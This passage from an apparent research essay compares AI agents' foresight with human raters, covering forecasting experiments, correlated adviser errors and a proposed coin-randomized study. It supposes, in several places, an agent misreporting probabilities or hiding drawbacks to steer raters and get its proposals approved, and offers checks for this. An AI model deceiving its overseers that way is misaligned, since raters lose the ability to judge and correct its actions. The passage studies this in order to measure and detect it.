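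The four models had an average Brier score of 0.055. If we treat them as the agent, we can calculate a rough foresight gap for each group. Ming sorted the people who had AI help into three working styles.

| Group | People | Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 35 | 0.147 | 0.092 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 | 0.049 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 | 0.262 |
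| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 | −0.017 |
| All aided people together | 42 | 0.136 | 0.081 |

On average, access to a model closed only about an eighth of the gap. Anyone in the aided group could have copied the model's answers, yet most did considerably worse than the model. The nine people who used it to check an earlier guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. By Ming's account, they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. The nine successful collaborators mostly explored what might make a forecast wrong and let the model handle the data.

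The overall average is more informative than the comparison of styles. Ming didn't assign the styles, and the successful collaborators also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning tests, so they might have done well with any method. Their lead over the models could also be chance (p = 0.06).

There are also reasons to be careful with the data. One participant had a negative Brier score, which is impossible, and Ming excluded that person. The remaining scores vary surprisingly little. The 95% interval for the unaided group runs from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that individuals' scores typically differed from the average by only about 0.01. With ten questions each, a single forecast of 90% for something that didn't happen would add 0.08 to a person's score, so luck alone should have spread the scores much more widely. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing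 a larger replication.

In a separate pool of 30 people, the assistant asked questions but withheld its answers. People who would otherwise have copied them scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that most of the benefit for these people comes from the model's forecast. If the assistant is good, a rater could often narrow the gap by copying it more.

### When the person adds nothing

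In chess, people eventually stopped being useful partners for computers. Schoenegger and colleagues, citing the former world champion Garry Kasparov, say that human players were much stronger than computers before 1994 and much weaker after 2004. In the decade between, a person working with a computer could make the decisive difference. The researchers warn that the benefit of keeping a person involved in forecasting might be similarly temporary.

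AI Impacts notes that the best chess program has been better than the best human since 1997. Together, these dates suggest that people remained useful for about seven years after that. So although AI forecasters are roughly as good as the best people, those people may still have something to add. Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, and raises the question of how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

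A rater can have a small aided gap just by adopting a good assistant's forecasts, as in the first table. But then nobody is checking the assistant, so its mistakes end up in the ratings.

Another option is to divide the cases between the AI and people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in fact-checking, using the AI's ratings where it was confident enough and people's ratings elsewhere. The combination was 3% more accurate than the AI alone. Overall accuracy was 90.4% with a majority vote of unassisted people, and barely higher, at 90.7%, when people were given the AI's search results and evidence. Showing them everything the AI had produced, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made the results worse.

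This arrangement depends on the AI being able to predict when it is likely to be wrong. It would have failed on the SciPredict questions about laboratory experiments, where the human experts could predict which of their own answers would be right but the models couldn't do the same for theirs. It would have made more sense there for the experts to decide which cases to keep.

A rater also has to judge how good the predicted consequences would be. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI support made demand forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered sales. Someone still had to decide whether less waste was worth the lost sales.

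### Advisers that make the same mistakes

Asking another model for a second opinion helps less if both models tend to be wrong in the same way. Suppose two advisers are right on average, and their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average forecast is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two advisers' forecasts leaves 50% of the error variance if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 90% if the correlation is 0.8. If each adviser's avoidable error is 0.04 on the Brier scale, the average forecast's is 0.020 in the first case and 0.036 in the second. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging even a thousand such advisers would leave 80% of the variance.

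Models can acquire the same errors because they learn from much of the same text, search the same news and sometimes copy the same market prices. Missing data probably explain why the 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge made large errors about the same families. *Great Models Think Alike* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable. If that continues, more capable assistants will forecast better but be less useful for catching an agent's errors.

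The aided gap also doesn't measure errors that the agent and the assistant share. If both are equally wrong about the migration, the gap is zero.

The problem gets worse when the agent chooses which action to propose. Suppose the agent's estimates are as noisy as the rater's were in the earlier model, and it proposes whichever of 100 actions it rates highest. On average, it overrates its choice by 0.56. An equally accurate assistant with independent errors would rate that action correctly on average. If the assistant's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the agent's, it will overrate the action by about 0.45, repeating most of the agent's error.

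Debate can partly avoid this, because the rater doesn't simply average the two opinions. In some of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic helped even though it ran on the same model as the system it criticized. But a critic can't point out a problem that neither copy of the model has detected.

#### More advisers, worse forecasts

Adding advisers can make a forecast worse. In the summer 2026 season of Metaculus's tournament, the team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points lower than the team of the ten best. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more also did worse than the team of ten.

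The spring season showed a similar pattern. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did progressively worse until the scores levelled off at about 50 bots. The differences among the small teams were mostly noise, but the lack of a clear gain from two bots to ten is what we would expect if the bots' errors were highly correlated. If the bots were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, going from two to ten would only reduce the error variance from 90% of a single bot's to 82%. In practice, each added bot was also probably weaker than the ones already on the team.

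A weaker adviser does less harm when its errors are less correlated with the better adviser's. If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, their simple average is more accurate than the better forecast alone as long as the weaker one's error variance is less than three times as large. If the correlation is 0.8, the average is less accurate than the better forecast once the weaker one's error variance is about 23% larger. A rater who knows the advisers' records can give the weaker ones less weight or leave them out, but there may be no record for an unfamiliar kind of action.

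A rater with a good assistant may gain more from a weaker model that makes different mistakes than from a second copy of the assistant. If the copy makes exactly the same errors, averaging the two doesn't reduce the error variance. Averaging the assistant with a model that has twice the error variance, but independent errors, would reduce the variance to 75% of the assistant's own.

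## The study that would settle the question

None of the experiments so far has measured all three foresight gaps on the same actions. The design proposed below is meant to do so. Nobody has run it, although research teams published several of its parts in 2026.

### The design

Researchers could recruit companies that already let AI agents change their software. They would run agents from four successive model generations at the same time, so that no generation is tested in an easier year. For each task, one agent would propose two actions, and an engineer at the company would confirm that both are acceptable. If a checkout is slow, for example, the agent might propose replacing the payment library and patching the old code.

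Before anyone changes the code, every agent and every rater gives probabilities for dated, observable effects of both options, such as whether the typical checkout will take under two seconds, or whether engineers will spend more than 40 hours on unplanned payment work. A coin toss then decides which action the company takes, and the researchers score the forecasts for that action after one week, three months and one year. The library's forced migration comes after six months, so only the one-year score would reflect it.

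The wording of a question can give away the consequence that raters are supposed to foresee. A rater who reads "Will the library force a database migration?" learns that a migration is possible, and is no longer predicting unaided. A question about unplanned hours covers the migration without naming it.

Some raters work alone, some see an agent's statement of the likely consequences and have time to check it, and some have an AI assistant one generation older than the agent. The three groups should be made up of different people, because raters can't set aside a consequence they have already read, and because the people in Ming's pilot who used a model to check an earlier guess did badly. Each decision needs nine ratings: one from a rater working alone, four from raters who each see a different agent's statement, and four from raters who each have an assistant of a different generation.

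Every agent also forecasts the effects of the other agents' proposals. Otherwise a new agent that took on harder projects could look like a worse forecaster. Because all agents forecast the same actions, the lone rater's score cancels out when we compare two generations of agents, and the unaided gap grows by exactly as much as the agents' scores improve. We still need the lone raters to measure the size of the gap. The rater's score doesn't cancel out of the changes in the checked and aided gaps, because a newer agent's statements and a newer assistant may improve the rater's forecasts too.

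The study could easily collect one more forecast, in which a copy of each agent predicts the shop's unplanned hours without knowing which action the company will take. If the copy did as well as the agent that knew, the agent's skill would lie in predicting shops rather than the effects of actions. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) proposes a test of a negotiation assistant that includes a similar predictor, which sees the conversation but not the assistant's next move.

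#### The audit

Because fixed questions miss effects that nobody thought to ask about, each agent and rater also lists the effects they expect. A year later, two auditors who haven't seen the lists independently record what each action led to, and the researchers count how many of these effects each agent and rater had listed.

Comparing two auditors' lists gives an estimate of how many effects both missed. If one lists 20 effects, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both, they have found 25 different effects. The standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which leaves about five undiscovered. This assumes that each auditor's misses are independent of the other's. If both tend to overlook the same subtle effects, the true total is higher.

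### Why a coin should choose

Records of past decisions can't replace the coin toss, because shops may adopt the payment library when their old systems are already failing. Similarly, Jiang and Wang point out that negotiators may make concessions when they already expect agreement, so recorded conversations may not show whether a concession would help in a different situation. With a coin toss, the choice of action doesn't depend on the state of the shop.

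Letting a coin choose also removes a reason to lie. In the earlier example, the agent improved its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.09 by giving the library a 5% chance instead of 60%, which steered the rater to the more predictable patch. With a coin flip, the same lie worsens the agent's expected score from 0.165 to 0.316, because half the time the company installs the library and tests the false forecast.

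The coin needn't be fair. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies markets in which experts predict the effects of several actions before someone chooses one. It proves that scoring can make honest reporting each expert's single best strategy only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Its method divides each score by the chance that the chosen action had of being picked. If the company takes its favorite action 90% of the time, the researchers would multiply scores for the other action by 10 and scores for the favorite by about 1.1. Forecasts for the two actions then count equally on average, but the results are noisier. When the forecasters' average scores are close, the study would need about 2.8 times as many decisions as with a fair coin.

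#### Alternatives to the coin

Companies may dislike leaving decisions to chance, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several other remedies. None of them would serve this study as well.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without randomizing. But a recommendation contains no probabilities, so researchers couldn't calculate a gap from it.

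*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. The decision maker judges each action by its most favorable forecast and, in equilibrium, picks the best action. This may suit a company that wants good advice, but the forecasts for the rejected action still go untested.

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for steering towards predictable actions by scoring only avoidable error. The library's 0.24 and the patch's 0.09 are entirely irreducible uncertainty. Once it is subtracted, an honest agent scores zero whichever action the rater takes, and the lie gains nothing. But nobody knows the irreducible uncertainty in advance. Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased estimate of the avoidable error, but it requires at least two outcomes for each action, and a company will usually make a particular change only once.

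For software, researchers can sometimes avoid the choice. In *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the training system runs several candidate changes from the same restored state and records which components each one breaks. The proposed study could do this for immediate effects. But a copy of the shop has no real customers, and no one can restore the world to an earlier state to see how the year would have gone otherwise.

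Choosing between actions by coin flip also limits what the study can measure. The company must be willing to take either action, so the results won't cover proposals that a sensible engineer would refuse. An agent's foresight may matter most for those proposals, or engineers' refusals may already prevent most of the harm.

### How many decisions the study needs

The study's design can start from FutureEval, the contest between AI bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the average difference between the two groups over 99 questions. Dividing half the interval's width, 3.62, by 1.98, the multiplier for a sample of this size, gives a standard error of about 1.8. Multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

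The number of questions needed to detect a true difference of d points is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times\text{SD}}{d}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a difference of one point, which corresponds to one forecaster typically giving 1% less probability to what happened, the formula gives about 2,600 questions. Detecting a difference of five points takes about 100.

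If each decision supplies one question at each horizon, nine half-hour ratings for each of 2,600 decisions would take 11,700 hours, or six to seven years of one person's working time. This work would be expensive but feasible for a large AI company.

The number of questions needed could be quite different for the effects of actions. The spread of scores depends on how much the forecasters disagree. In the second quarter of 2025, when the bots and professionals disagreed more, it was about 42 points. At that spread, detecting a one-point difference takes about 13,700 questions. An ordinary rater will probably disagree with a strong agent even more, but larger disagreements can also mean a larger gap in scores, which is easier to detect. Suppose that for every decision the best forecast is 0.30, the agent's is 0.25 and the rater's is 0.10. The Brier gap then averages 0.0375 with a standard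 deviation of 0.14, so about 105 decisions would be enough.

Comparing predictions of rare harms takes far more data. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of destroying customer records, and the agent correctly estimates that chance while the rater puts it at 1%. Detecting the difference between their predictions takes more than 6,000 decisions.

Several questions about the same action also provide less information than the same number of questions about different actions. If the researchers ask five questions about each action and the score differences have a correlation of 0.5, they need three times as many questions, or 7,800 about 1,560 actions.

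Extra raters also can't make up for too few actions. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 practitioners predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and they agreed so often that the 15 were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent experts. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

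Researchers might also want to know whether newer agents' *proposals* are harder for raters to foresee. Testing this means comparing gaps on different sets of actions, so the noise in both sets adds up. Assuming the same spread as in the spring, detecting a one-point difference would take about 10,300 decisions, half proposed by each generation of agents.

### What each result would mean

The researchers should decide in advance how much growth counts as widening. With 2,600 independent questions and a standard deviation of 18 points, the 95% interval would extend about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero growth would therefore rule out growth of one point. A small study that found no significant growth could easily have missed growth of that size.

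| Result as agents improve | What it would mean | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Every gap widens | The argument holds at the tested horizons. Ratings become relatively less informed even when raters can check claims or use AI. | Newer agents had information that the raters and assistants never received. |
| Only the unaided gap widens | Agents pull ahead of people working alone, but stated consequences and AI help each let raters keep up. | Agents stated the consequences honestly because they knew they were in a study. |
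| Gaps widen at short horizons and vanish at long ones | Better agents foresee more of the near future, but nobody foresees much of the distant future. | Too few one-year outcomes, or questions that only a base rate could answer. |
| No gap widens | The premise that greater capability brings a growing advantage fails for these actions. | Newer agents withheld more of what they predicted, or all the agents were already near the ceiling. |

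The third result would be only partly reassuring, because even with a gap of zero after a year, the rater's score could still be a poor guide to the action's effects by then.

The results could also be mixed. If the checked gap widened while the aided gap shrank, agents' own statements would be a poor way to inform raters, and companies would do better to buy independent assistants. If newer agents named many more of the effects that the auditors later found, their advantage would have grown even without higher accuracy on the fixed questions.

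### What could mislead the researchers

An agent may report less than it predicts. Because of the coin, an agent that wants a good forecasting score does best by reporting honestly, but one that wants its proposal approved may still hide a drawback. Suppose it believes a migration has an 80% chance of causing a problem but reports 50%. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, and its measured advantage over a rater who says 30% falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If stronger agents conceal more, the measured gap could stay flat while the real one grows. A partial check is to ask a separate copy of the agent, with no stake in the proposal, for the same forecast. If the copy's forecasts are consistently more pessimistic and more accurate, the first agent is probably concealing some of what it predicts.

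Leaked outcomes have the opposite effect. Using old decisions would save a year of waiting, but newer models may have been trained on text about the results, which would make the gap seem to grow. Even in a new study, early outcomes can help with later forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that records of past experiments improved predictions of untried changes in all five research environments tested, raising the average rank correlation with measured gains by 0.27. The researchers should therefore give such records to everyone or to no one. They should also record when an agent tests a change in a copy of the shop, since the test partly reveals the one-week result.

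Forecasts can also change the outcome. If the shop's engineers see a forecast that gives a migration a 90% chance, they may upgrade the database early and make the forecast wrong. The people who carry out the action should not see the forecasts, and the raters who see them should have no part in the work. Researchers would still have to warn the company about a serious danger. They should keep those cases in the results but report them separately, because dropping them would remove some of the agents' most valuable predictions.

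The hardest problem may be choosing what to measure. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a 2025 experiment in which the blockchain network let a play-money market and its usual grants council each choose five projects to fund, aiming to increase the total value of assets deposited in applications on its network. A commenter on Optimism's forum noted that the market seemed to have predicted an increase of about $239 million, while the actual gain was about $31 million, and suspected that much of that gain came from rising token prices. Anyone can look up the value of deposits, but it can rise without anybody using the network more.

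Unplanned engineering hours have similar weaknesses, since a company can keep them low by postponing necessary repairs. The researchers could also have the agents and raters predict how the company's owner will judge the decision a year later, when the owner knows about the migration and everything else the auditors found. That judgement is more subjective, but it's closer to what a rating is supposed to predict.

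### The parts that already exist

The full combination is rare even in research on predicting people. Jiang and Wang examined 113 works on AI systems that model others. Only nine measured, in their main evaluation, a real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only two of those properly scored a forecast of the response. One concerned an educational game, and the other concerned people's trust in robots. Jiang and Wang found no such test in any of the 25 works that used language models. They caution that their searches missed relevant work, so the count doesn't show how rare these tests are in the field as a whole.

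In the game study, a model's predictions of players' responses improved while the teaching policy chosen with that model did worse. The extra accuracy apparently didn't help with the choices that mattered, which is another reason to record how good the outcomes were as well as who predicted them.

Machine-learning research has come closer to the proposed design. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to existing programs. Five models then predicted each program's new score. Half the time, the researchers had asked for plausible changes that would make the program worse, so the forecasters couldn't simply assume improvement.

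For the 269 changes with usable results, the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.13 for Kimi K3. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's figure was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a study of a single kind of work could badly misjudge the size of the gap. Most changes had modest effects, so a few large ones can dominate the average.

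To judge whether a model's predictions are too cautious, it makes more sense to start from the predictions than from the outcomes. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too bold. Bansal and colleagues start from the outcomes and conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because even the best model predicted only about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was two. But a well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information should also make cautious predictions, which will look too small beside the largest outcomes.

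The experiment had no human raters, and the programs ran for at most 15 minutes, so it can't measure any of the three gaps or show how they change with the horizon. The team also ran each change only once and therefore doesn't know how well a perfect forecaster could have done.

A cheap first step would be to add engineers as raters and have them predict the same 269 results alone, with a model's stated reasons, or with an assistant. If their scores varied as much as scores did in FutureEval's spring season, 269 results would be enough to detect a difference of about three points. The researchers would need new changes for each later generation of agents, though, because Bansal and colleagues have published their data and future models may train on it.
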